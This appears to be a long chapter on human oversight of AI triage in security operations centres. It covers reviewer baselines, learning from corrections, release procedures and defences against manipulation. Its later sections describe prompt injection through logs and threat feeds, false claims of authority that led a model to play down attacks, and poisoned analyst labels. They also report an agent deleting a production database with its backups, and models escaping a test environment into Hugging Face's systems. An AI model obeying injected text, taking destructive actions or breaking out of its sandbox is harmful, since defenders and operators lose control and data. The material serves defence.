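Decision times and override rates are easy to collect, but both need a baseline for comparison. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts who sorted the same queue escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of it. An override rate that looks low for one analyst could be normal for another, so each reviewer needs a personal baseline from cases they review without seeing the AI's verdict. The four analysts in the study made 13,798 decisions in sessions of about 45 minutes. If each worked two sessions, they spent less than two seconds per alert on average, which may explain why they agreed so little.

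An override rate becomes informative when compared with the error rate found in the audit. Suppose the audit sample shows that 2.7% of benign verdicts are wrong, but reviewers overturn only 0.3% of all benign verdicts. Even if every correction is right, they catch at most one error in nine.

| Measure | Reading that suggests a nominal review | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded attacks | Reviewers catch far fewer when the AI has marked them benign | The cases with a verdict were harder |
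| Decision time | Most decisions take less time than opening the evidence would | Many alerts have the same known cause |
| Override rate | Reviewers overturn far fewer verdicts than the audit finds wrong | The audit covered different kinds of alert |
| Change during a turn | Reviewers catch fewer seeded cases after many approvals | Harder cases came later |
| Written reasons | Reviewers copy the AI's wording even when it is wrong | The AI's draft was correct and complete |

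The seeded cases deserve the most weight because they measure whether reviewers catch the AI's errors. Time spent and pages read are weaker measures, since a slow analyst who reads every page may miss errors that an experienced one catches quickly.

If the test results are poor, the SOC can remove low-value requests, hide the AI's verdict or shorten analysts' review turns, and then repeat the test. If the results don't improve, it should stop counting human approval as a safeguard and decide whether the AI is accurate enough to make those decisions alone. If it isn't, the SOC has to give analysts time to investigate the cases themselves.

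## Using reviewers' corrections to improve the AI

When a reviewer overturns an AI's verdict, the SOC can use the correction to settle that case and to change how the system handles similar ones later. Reusing corrections makes good ones more valuable, but the system may also repeat one analyst's mistake on thousands of alerts.

### Four ways to apply a correction

Suppose an AI flags a company's nightly backup as data theft, and an analyst closes the alert as benign. The SOC could edit the detection rule to ignore transfers from the backup server. It could give a language model the backup schedule, or instruct it to check the schedule before judging a large transfer. It could add the alert to the training data of a classifier (a model that sorts alerts into categories) and retrain it. Or it could have the AI defer to an analyst on unusual transfers from that server.

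| Change | How fast | How to reverse it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a detection rule | Minutes, plus testing | Restore the old rule and search the logs for anything it missed | Every event that matches the rule |
| Add context or instructions to a language model | From the next case | Delete the text | Context affects the cases where the model uses it, but an instruction may affect every case |
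| Retrain a classifier | Days or weeks, mostly spent collecting labels | Restore the old model | Potentially every alert, including types nobody corrected |
| Change when the AI defers | At once for a fixed threshold, gradually for a learned policy | Restore the old threshold or policy | Which cases people see, and how many |

The SOC should usually choose the narrowest change that would have prevented the mistake. If the rule ignores the backup server entirely, an intruder who takes over that server can copy data without raising an alert. If the SOC gives the AI the backup schedule instead, the AI can still flag a transfer at the wrong hour or to the wrong address. The effects of retraining are the hardest to predict, because the classifier might learn that large night-time transfers are harmless on every server.

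### Learning from analysts' triage

A system can also respond to corrections without retraining. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The classifier predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, and most of its inputs are counts of analysts' recent actions. For example, it uses the share of alerts of the same type that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, both at that customer and across all customers. It also uses the same shares for each account or computer named in the alert.

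When an analyst investigates an alert about a stolen account, these counts change within five minutes, and the next alert about that account gets a higher score. The long-term counts capture local patterns, such as a customer's network scanner constantly raising false alarms.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. Sophos reports a false negative rate of 1.36%, which it says works out to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same incident raised another alert that AACT did not close. These are the company's own figures, and it counted an alert as wrongly closed only if an analyst checked it and disagreed with the closure.

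### Learning to defer, step by step

AACT learns what analysts would decide. Learning to defer concerns a different question, which is when the AI should ask them. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, built a system that keeps adjusting its answer:

1. An initial model, made of four classifiers, gives each alert one of five priorities: critical, high, medium, low or normal.
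2. The system looks for an identical alert that an analyst has already judged. If there is one, it copies the analyst's priority.
3. For any other alert, a second model, the deferral agent, compares the alert with those that analysts have judged. It then either accepts the initial priority or defers to an analyst.
4. If the agent defers, the analyst sets the final priority, and the system stores the answer.
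5. The agent receives a reward. Deferring an alert that needed correcting earns 9 points if the alert was really critical, 7 if high, 5 if medium, 3 if low and 1 if normal. An unnecessary deferral loses 5 points, and accepting the initial priority earns nothing.
6. The agent updates its estimate of how much reward each choice will bring in similar cases.

The agent also makes some choices at random to discover which deferrals are useful. The share of random choices falls from 75% at the start of the experiment to about 7% by the end.

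The rewards imply a threshold for deferring to an analyst, similar to the one for automatic containment. Let x be the probability that an alert is critical and the initial model has missed this. If the initial priority is otherwise correct, deferring has an expected reward of 9x − 5(1 − x), which is positive only when x is above 5/14, or about 36%. Few SOCs would want to wait until the risk of a missed critical alert was that high before asking an analyst. Jalalvand and colleagues note that a SOC can change the reward values, and it should calculate the resulting threshold before it does.

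They tested the system on UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, two public datasets of network traffic that contain attacks. Each test simulated 12 weeks with about 400 alerts an hour. A simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews and always gave the correct answer from the dataset. They compared the system with the initial model alone and with a fixed rule that deferred whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

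| System | Critical alerts prioritised correctly, UNSW-NB15 | Critical alerts prioritised correctly, CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Fixed deferral rule | 86.4% | 60.0% of the 81% it processed |
| Learned deferral | 97.7% | 100% of the 63% it processed |

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 excludes critical alerts that arrived after the analyst's time had run out. Those alerts kept the initial model's priority, which was right 62.4% of the time. With them included, learned deferral got about 86% of critical alerts right, compared with about 60% for the fixed rule.

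On UNSW-NB15, deferrals fell from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500, but the fixed rule deferred even fewer alerts. Some of the extra accuracy therefore required extra analyst time. On CICIDS2017, deferrals stayed at about 13 an hour. A deferral agent without the initial model, tested as a third comparison, processed only 6.5% of the alerts on one dataset and 15.6% on the other.

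The results with real analysts would probably be worse. Jalalvand and colleagues point out that a wrong answer would stay in the store, and the system would copy it to every identical alert without further review.

### Asking about the most useful cases

Active learning also selects cases for analysts, but does so to improve the model. It chooses the cases whose labels would help most, often those hardest for the model to classify. When attacks are rare, however, most of these cases turn out to be harmless, so the model gets few new examples of attacks.

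Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, address this by asking about two kinds of alert. Their system monitors the scores a classifier gives to incoming alerts. When the scores shift, it selects recent alerts for labelling, half with scores closest to the threshold for flagging and half with the highest scores. Once it has at least 32 labels, it adds a few small decision trees to the classifier.

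The researchers tested this on two public datasets, AIT-ADS and BOTSv1, in which about 1% of the alerts or events were attacks. The answers again came from the datasets, not from analysts. False alarm rates are per million harmless events.

| Dataset | Method | Answers used | False alarms per million | Attack events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS | No updates | 0 | 9,532 | 41 |
| AIT-ADS | Random questions at fixed intervals | 2,000 | 9,532 | 41 |
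| AIT-ADS | Random questions when scores shift | 682 | 16,590 | 37 |
| AIT-ADS | PACT | 532 | 5,467 | 45 |
| BOTSv1 | No updates | 0 | 27,023 | 3,280 |
| BOTSv1 | Random questions at fixed intervals | 2,000 | 316,540 | 0 |
| BOTSv1 | Random questions when scores shift | 782 | 999,455 | 0 |
| BOTSv1 | PACT | 382 | 21,271 | 3,280 |

PACT cut false alarms by 43% on AIT-ADS and 21% on BOTSv1 with a few hundred answers. On AIT-ADS, it missed only four more of about 5,700 attack events, but its average recall during periods with attacks fell from 82% to 72%. That average weights each period equally, whether it has two attack events or hundreds, so a few misses in periods with few events lower it considerably. Those misses may matter most, because a careful intruder may leave only two events.

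Updating on random questions made the classifier much worse on BOTSv1. It caught every attack, but in one case only because it also flagged almost every harmless event. This may be because the researchers did not reset the threshold after an update. The classifier flagged anything scoring above about 0.000006, so even a small rise in all the scores could have pushed nearly everything over the threshold. A SOC should therefore recalculate the threshold whenever it updates a classifier.

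Raising the threshold was no substitute for new answers. On BOTSv1, it cut false alarms to 28 per million, but the classifier then missed 22,273 of about 32,600 attack events.

### Learning how analysts investigate

A corrected verdict shows little about how the analyst reached it. *ContextBuddy*, the investigation assistant that presents evidence without recommending an answer, learns which evidence analysts consult. Its developers had too few records of real investigations, so they trained software agents to play the analysts. Each agent requested groups of data, such as packet counts or timing, until it was ready to classify a network event. The assistant then learned to imitate those requests and suggest useful data for new alerts.

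Its suggestions improved the agents' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another. The suggestions also led the agents to reverse about 15 correct decisions, including four where an agent reclassified a real attack as harmless.

In a study of 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24% with the assistant. Participants without it saw all the data, while those with it saw only what it suggested, so some of the benefit may have come from having less to read. An assistant that imitates analysts can also preserve their bad habits. If a team never checks the on-call rota, an assistant trained on its investigations will have no examples of that check to learn from.

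In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) want to teach AI agents what analysts know but have never written down. The team, from George Mason University and the University of South Florida, builds on more than a decade of fieldwork in which researchers took jobs in security operations centers and learned the work as apprentices. The team proposes treating a language model as an apprentice too. The model suggests a step in an investigation, and the analyst accepts it or explains why it is wrong. The explanation can then become an instruction, a document the model looks up, or training data.

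At the university whose analysts used the Companion, for example, the AI was unsure about a kind of network tunnel that students often set up. An analyst who only changes the verdict to "benign" teaches a model that one alert was harmless. Adding "students in the dormitories often use these, but check any that start from a server" also teaches it why, and when that reason doesn't apply.

Albanese and colleagues offer lessons from a preliminary case study with a real SOC to illustrate that the approach is feasible. They do not set out to show that such an agent makes fewer mistakes. They claim that their framework would have significantly helped against the attacks on Sony Pictures in 2014 and the Democratic National Committee in 2016, but this is speculation in hindsight.

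### Attacks that never get a label

The most serious problem with learning from corrections is that reviewers can only correct what they see. If analysts review only the alerts that the AI escalates, nobody catches the real attacks among the alerts it closes. If the SOC then retrains the AI with every closed alert marked "benign", the AI learns to treat those attacks as harmless.

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts of one type each month, and 50 of them are attacks. The AI correctly estimates the risk at 5% and escalates 200 of the alerts, but it can't tell which alerts are attacks, so analysts find only 10 of the 50. The other 40 go into the training data as benign, and the next version learns a risk of 1%. If the AI escalates alerts in proportion to their estimated risk, it will escalate only 40 alerts the following month.

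The last column of the table shows what happens if analysts also investigate a random eighth of the closed alerts in the second month.

| | Month 1 | Month 2, no random review | Month 2, random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Attacks found among them | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Closed alerts reviewed at random | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Attacks found among those | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Attacks still missed | 40 | 48 | 42 |
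| Risk the next version learns | 1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Alerts escalated the month after | 40 | 8 | 200 |

Without random review, the AI's record looks perfect in both months, because every attack the SOC knows about is one the AI escalated. With it, each attack found in the sample stands for eight among the closed alerts. If a is the number of attacks among escalated alerts, and m the number found by reviewing n of the C closed alerts, the estimated risk across all N alerts is

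(a + m × C/n) / N

In this case, that is (2 + 6 × 960/120) / 1,000, or 5%. Random review restores the correct estimate even after the AI has learned a false one. The SOC might then decide to send every alert of this type to an analyst, which it would not have considered at a risk of 0.2%.

These are averages, and a sample of 120 could easily contain three attacks or nine. Attacks are usually far rarer than 5%, so most random samples would contain none, as with the audits of closed alerts. The SOC therefore needs other sources of labels, such as incidents that customers report, authorised test attacks and searches for intruders that no detector flagged. Whenever the team learns of an incident, it should find every related alert that the AI closed and correct its label.

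Sophos faced this problem because AACT had already closed 728,834 of the 1,202,868 alerts in the company's six-month dataset. If Sophos had trained the model on those closures, about 61% of the training labels would have come from the model itself. Turcotte and colleagues left those closures out of the training data and sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, with each type of alert equally represented. This prevents the most common types from filling the sample, but the SOC then has to weight each type by its true volume when it calculates an overall error rate.

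If the closed alerts were left out and not sampled, the AI's training data would lack attacks that look ordinary, because the AI usually escalates the alerts that look worst.

Neither learned deferral nor active learning removes the need for random review. The agent in Jalalvand and colleagues' system receives no reward for accepting a verdict, right or wrong, so it can learn of a mistake only by deferring the case. Its random choices help, but on UNSW-NB15 it never received the alerts that the initial model had labelled normal. This did no harm in the test because the initial model had not labelled any attacks normal, but a live SOC couldn't know that in advance. PACT selects alerts near the threshold or with the highest scores for review, so it seldom selects an attack that its classifier confidently labels harmless. Poorly chosen rewards can make matters worse, as they may have in Canale's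 experiments, where a small model closed more unfamiliar attacks after reinforcement learning.

### Inconsistent labels

Both incidents that AACT missed completely began with analysts mislabeling alerts. At Sophos, customers usually report such mistakes, so the labels are mostly right by the time the company retrains the model. But the live counts use a label within minutes, before anyone can correct it. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to labels that several analysts agree on.

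Analysts may also disagree because they are answering different questions. If a scan from outside found nothing to exploit, one analyst may label it "malicious" because someone meant harm, and another may label it "benign" because nobody needs to act. A classifier trained on both labels will partly learn which analyst was on shift. The form should therefore have separate fields for whether the activity was an attack and whether it needs a response. It should also include a "not enough evidence" option, so that guesses don't become training data. Attackers may also cause false labels deliberately, which requires different defences.

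### New attacks and forgotten ones

Attacks change, so a classifier has to learn from recent cases and be tested on newer ones. Turcotte and colleagues always trained on earlier alerts and tested on later ones. If they had mixed the dates, the model could have trained on alerts that came after the ones it was tested on, and scored better than it would in use.

Some attacks end before the system can learn from them. The attack in BOTSv1 lasted 47 minutes, after 28 quiet days. Most of PACT's updates took place outside those 47 minutes, so it missed the same number of attack events as the classifier without updates. During a fast attack, an analyst will help sooner by writing a temporary detection rule than by labeling examples for retraining.

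Training a model on new cases can also make it worse at old ones. A classifier updated for six months with phishing but no ransomware may become worse at recognising ransomware. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into each update. Ndichu and colleagues tried a simple form of replay and found no improvement, so a SOC should test whether an updated model still recognises older threats even if it uses replay. It should run the same tests after changing a language model's instructions, since Litvak found that new instructions alone could make a model miss nearly all phishing.

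### Releasing a new version

Sophos can retrain its model in about 26 minutes, so checking a new version will usually take much longer than producing it. The following procedure works for all four kinds of change.

1. **Check the corrections.** A second analyst judges a random sample without seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's answer. If they often disagree, the team clarifies its labels before using them. The second analyst also checks every correction that would create a rule for closing or suppressing alerts.
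2. **Run a fixed test set.** It contains confirmed attacks of every important type, including old and rare ones, along with harmless activity that resembles them. Nobody may use these cases for training. The team adds new attacks over time but reports the original cases separately, so that scores remain comparable.
3. **Compare the new version with the old one.** Both judge the same recent alerts, but only the old version's decisions take effect. Analysts investigate the alerts on which the two disagree, starting with those that only the new version would close. They also check a random sample of the alerts that both would close, because the two versions may share a blind spot.
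4. **Release it gradually.** The new version starts with low-risk alerts, and random review of closed alerts continues.
5. **Prepare the rollback.** Before the release, the team decides which results would make it restore the old version, and who can order this at night. It keeps the old model together with its rules, instructions and thresholds, since an old model may fail with a new threshold.

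A higher total score can hide new failures. Suppose the old version catches 180 of 200 test attacks and the new one catches 184. The new version may have simply caught four more, or it may have caught fourteen that the old one missed and missed ten that the old one caught. If those ten are all ransomware, the SOC should not release the new version.

An urgent change can skip some of these steps if it only makes the system escalate more alerts. A mistake then wastes analysts' time, but they will notice it quickly. A change that makes the system close more alerts should go through every step, because wrongly closed alerts disappear from the queue.

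Restoring the old version does not reopen the alerts that the faulty version closed, so the system should record which version closed each alert. After a rollback, the team can run the old version on the alerts the faulty version closed and send analysts any that the old version would have escalated.

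## Protecting the AI and its reviewers from manipulation

An attacker who expects a SOC to use AI can try to influence its decisions as well as hide the attack. The table lists four places where this can happen, and a safeguard for one does little to protect the other three.

| What the attacker influences | What can go wrong | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| The material the AI reads | The AI calls an attack harmless or proposes a damaging action | Mark text from outsiders, and limit in code what the AI can do |
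| The summary the reviewer reads | The reviewer agrees to close a case without seeing the evidence | Show original records that the AI can't edit |
| The labels the AI learns from | Later versions ignore a whole type of attack | Record who supplied each label, and limit how far one account can change the system |
| The identity of the approver | An impostor approves an action | Separate login for approvals, and a second approver for irreversible actions |

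### Prompt injection in security tools

Prompt injection happens when an AI mistakes text in the material it is analyzing for an instruction and follows it. Security tools are unusually exposed because attackers write much of that material. A log of failed logins may record whatever username the visitor typed, and a web server's log records the address the visitor requested. Attackers also choose the wording of their emails and the names of their files. They don't need a network account for most of this, because the SOC's own software collects the text and passes it to the AI.

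An attacker's text can also reach the AI indirectly. Many SOCs look up suspicious addresses in threat-intelligence feeds, which are external databases of known attackers. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, point out that an attacker could add a misleading description to a feed, which would have no effect until an alert led the AI to look it up. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should assume attackers can place their own words in any log the AI analyses. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are already developing tools for such indirect attacks.

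In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such text works. They gave GPT-4o-mini artificial logs of attacks, each with one of four types of injected text, and asked it to classify the event, summarise it or recommend a response. An injection counted as successful if the model called the attack harmless, left it out of the summary, played it down or advised doing nothing. The table shows the average success rate across the four types.

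| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of allowed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% |

These averages understate the danger from a skilled attacker, because two of the four types hardly ever worked. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. False claims of authority worked 68% of the time without a defence and 15% with marking. The rate was 33% when the model also had to choose from fixed answers, because this does not stop it from choosing the wrong one. A SOC that tests its AI only with blunt orders will therefore overestimate how safe it is.

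Summaries were the weakest point. Without a defence, one type of injection spoiled 96% of them. The spoiled summaries left out the attack or softened it but did not label the event "benign", so software that searched for that false label would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer who read only the summary would have had little reason to object.

The model was small and dated, and the logs were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Pandey and Bhujang also did not test agents that can search logs or take action, which they expect to be more vulnerable.

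### Why a permission in code is stronger than an instruction

Telling the model to ignore any instructions in the logs is not a reliable defense. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers solved that by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no firm boundary between them to enforce. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with privileges that an outsider can trick it into using, and thinks the flaw may never be completely fixed.

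A prompt instruction such as "never close an alert about the payment server" makes closure less likely, but the model's output also depends on everything else it reads, including the attacker's text. If the ticketing system instead rejects every request from the AI's account to close such an alert, the alert stays open whatever the model writes. The attacker would then have to find a flaw in the ticketing system, which the SOC can test and repair like other software.

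*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a response system built on this principle. The model can only pick an action from a short list, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and name the target. It can't write commands. Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, fills in a prepared command, and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters.

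Gazani and colleagues also restrict the model to an approved list of answers, but they ask the model itself to check that its answer is on the list. Text that misled the model could mislead it again during the check. One line of code can compare an answer with a list, so there is no reason to use a model for this.

A list of permitted actions still leaves two gaps. The model can choose a permitted action but apply it to the wrong target, so the software also needs a list of servers and accounts that the AI may not touch. The model can also choose to do nothing, which is often what an intruder wants. Gazani and colleagues' approved list, for example, includes "none". A SOC should therefore limit the AI's permission to close alerts as strictly as its permission to isolate computers.

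### What official guidance recommends

David C notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models. The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends using OWASP's work to identify threats. Its example of prompt injection is a phishing email whose hidden text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

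Much of the guidance concerns controls outside the model. System designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. Agents get only the permissions their task requires and can't change them. Under the guidance, organisations should also use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out letting an AI disable an administrator's account, and perhaps letting it close alerts about important systems.

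IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes what can happen without such limits. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database along with its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Nobody had attacked the agent, but an attacker who could steer it would have had the same permission.

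The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that limits outside the model can fail too. According to an account the Australian Signals Directorate published that month, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a restricted environment, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI was running, used it to reach the internet, and then got into Hugging Face's systems to try to complete the test. Although this was not prompt injection either, it matters for the defence because a boundary in code is only as strong as the software that enforces it. The SOC therefore has to keep that software updated and watch for attempts to get around it.

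### Six defences applied to one alert

Suppose a company's file server sends 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at night, and an AI is the first to read the alert. One of the file names includes a statement that the security team has approved the transfer.

Software labels the file name as text from an unknown author before the model sees it. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, marking untrusted text cut the average success rate of injections from 27% to 17%, which is useful but far from enough. The SOC can add a filter that uses a model to look for injected instructions. Koutidis and colleagues' filter raised the share of hostile inputs caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. However, their hostile inputs came from general collections of harmful prompts, so the filter might do worse against a plausible lie about an approved transfer.

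A filter that blocks an alert's text must also send the alert to an analyst. If the system dropped the alert, the attacker would have succeeded in getting it ignored. Harmless log entries rarely contain instructions to an AI, so a blocked attempt is good evidence of an attack. Gazani and colleagues display such attempts on the analysts' dashboard.

**The SOC should decide in advance what the model may close or change.** The SOC sets a rule in code that any transfer above 10 gigabytes from a file server goes to an analyst, regardless of the model's output. Canale's policy, which sent the riskiest alerts to analysts before the model ran, works the same way. The rule should use facts that the attacker can't easily rewrite, such as the amount of data and the importance of the server.

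David C relays a stricter principle from an online discussion, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it reads. An intruder has no right to close alerts, so a model that reads logs containing an intruder's text could never close one by itself. This is a reasonable rule for important systems, but few busy SOCs would accept it for every alert.

**The analyst should see original records that the AI can't edit.** The display shows the size, destination and file names next to the AI's summary. Ordinary software takes them directly from the log store, which the AI's account can read but not write to. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. The display should also mark which words came from outside, so the analyst doesn't mistake the sentence in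 the file name for a colleague's note.

**Approvers should authenticate separately.** The analyst decides to disable the account that started the transfer. The account belongs to an administrator, so disabling it requires a manager's approval. If the manager could approve by replying in a chat, anyone who had taken over the manager's chat account could approve too. The manager should instead log in to a separate approval system with a hardware key that the AI can't use. The system ties the approval to one action on one account and makes it expire after a few minutes, so nobody can reuse it. An approval request can also mislead the manager, for example by making a damaging action sound routine, so the system should generate the description from the command it will run.

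**Two people should approve irreversible actions.** The incident lead later wants to wipe the server. A second person has to agree, because a wipe would destroy evidence and a single deceived or dishonest approver could otherwise order it. For high-stakes actions, the guidance recommends a person's approval in addition to agreement between several AI agents. Agreement adds little if the agents have all read the same misleading text, or if both people have read the same summary. The second approver should therefore read the original records before seeing the first one's decision.

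The system should log every decision, including what the model read and wrote, each tool it used, the version of the rules in force, and who approved what. David C recommends also recording failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may give a warning. These logs will contain the attacker's text, so an AI that later searches them needs the same protections against manipulation.

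### Where a human reviewer helps

The analyst has reason to doubt the claim of approval, because security teams don't normally announce their decisions in file names. An analyst who knows the team may also know that it had nothing planned that night. The analyst can then call the security team to check, as a help desk would before a password reset, and the attacker's text can't change the team's answer.

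A reviewer who doesn't investigate may do no better than the AI. A false claim of authority in a log can persuade a tired analyst for much the same reason that it misled GPT-4o-mini, and phishing emails are designed to deceive people. Someone who reads only the AI's summary has less information than the AI, which had access to the log. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed far more attacks when the AI gave them a false verdict.

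A SOC should therefore require an outside check when a case depends on a claim of permission. To close the case, the reviewer would have to name the person who confirmed the permission, because a log entry recording approval would not be enough. The SOC can test whether reviewers make this check by planting cases that contain a false claim and counting how often reviewers contact anyone.

### Poisoned feedback

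An attacker can also influence what the AI learns. In a 2020 paper from Airbus, *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning*, Dey, Velay and colleagues describe a gradual form of this called frog-boiling. A detector that keeps learning what is normal on a network may come to accept an attacker's activity if it changes slowly enough. The researchers propose having analysts label the alerts so that the detector doesn't learn unsupervised.

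Those labels then become a target for attackers. In Dey and colleagues' design, the system drops any new alert that is similar enough to a stored false alarm. One wrong label could therefore suppress alerts about later attacks. An attacker could add such a label by stealing an analyst's account, or get an honest analyst to add it by deceiving them.

**Label provenance** means recording which account supplied each label, when it did so, what evidence the analyst opened, and whether the AI's verdict was on the screen. If the SOC later learns that someone stole an account in March, it can find and remove every label the account has supplied since then and retrain the model. Without these records, it might have to discard months of good labels as well.

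**A limit on each account's influence** reduces the damage a stolen account can do before anyone notices. Suppose nine analysts together label 20 alerts of one type in a day and decide that 10 need investigation, while a stolen account closes another 80 as benign. The share needing investigation falls from 50% to 10%. If the system counts at most five labels per account, the share is 10 out of 25, or 40%. The limit matters most for systems that learn quickly, such as the Sophos classifier, whose counts change within minutes of an analyst's decision. However, it also slows learning from an honest specialist who handles most alerts of one type.

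**A trusted test set** can reveal poisoning that the other measures miss. The fixed set from the release procedure works if neither the AI nor ordinary analyst accounts can change it, but it will miss poisoning that affects only types of attack it doesn't contain. Dey and colleagues also keep a random sample of past normal events for rebuilding a damaged model. Because the detector decides which events are normal, the sample may include the activity of a patient intruder, so a SOC should keep copies of the sample from before any suspected intrusion.

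### Two suppression rules compared

**Setting suppression rules to expire** limits how long a mistake can last. Take an alert that appears about four times a day, whenever an unfamiliar program on a finance server contacts an outside address. One company silences the alert permanently after one account marks it benign three times. Another requires two reviewers to judge the alert separately before silencing it, and the rule expires after 30 days unless two reviewers renew it.

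| | Three dispositions from one account | Two reviewers, 30-day expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Can one stolen account silence the alert? | Yes, within a day | No |
| Chance that honest reviewers silence a real attack | About 46% | About 3% |
| Alerts hidden before anyone must look again | No limit, about 1,460 a year | About 120 |
| Staff time per rule | None | 20 minutes a month |

The chances of an honest mistake are only illustrative. They are based on the miss rates in Microsoft's trial, which were 46% for analysts who saw the AI's false verdict and 17% for those who worked without it. Under the first rule, the chance stays near 46% if the AI has called the alerts harmless, because an analyst who misjudges the first alert will probably misjudge two more like it. Under the second rule, two people who don't see the AI's verdict would both have to be wrong. If their errors are independent, the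 chance is 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%. If both see the false verdict, the chance rises to at least 21%, and it could approach 46% if the same detail misleads them both.

An attacker who gets past the second rule still has up to 30 days, enough time to copy a great deal of data. The company could shorten the period to a week on servers that hold customer records. It should also limit the rule to the program and address that the reviewers checked. At each renewal, the reviewers need to look at a few of the alerts the rule has hidden, or they will only be confirming their earlier opinion.

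### What the defences cost in time

Koutidis and colleagues measured the delay from their filter on a single desktop-class computer. The other figures are rough estimates for a mid-sized SOC.

| Defence | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Almost none per alert, after a few days of setting up |
| Filtering with a model | About 14 seconds per alert, compared with 0.3 for one unprotected call |
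| Limits in code | Less than a second per action, plus a few hours a month to review exceptions |
| Reading original records | One to three minutes per reviewed case |
| Separate login for approvals | About 20 seconds per approval |
| Second approver | 5 to 10 minutes by day, possibly an hour at night |
| Logging | None per alert, plus several hours a month to check the records |
| Provenance and limits on accounts | None per label once the software is in place |
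| Renewing suppression rules | 20 minutes per rule each month, or about 33 hours for 100 rules |
| Maintaining the test set | One or two days a month |

At 14 seconds each, 4,500 alerts a day would keep one such computer busy for nearly 18 hours. Faster hardware would help, but a lighter filter may miss too many hostile inputs. When Koutidis and colleagues had a small model decide which inputs needed the full check, the typical delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but the share of hostile inputs caught fell to 58%. They advise against relying on the full filter where a response has to be immediate. Quick, reversible actions can instead rely on the limits in code, which add almost no delay.

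The second approver causes the longest delay, and at night may not answer at all. If each of two people on call answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, both will do so only 81% of the time, so the company needs a third person in reserve. The delay does little harm if only irreversible actions, such as wiping a server, need a second approver, because the AI or a single analyst can isolate the server first and leave the wipe until morning.
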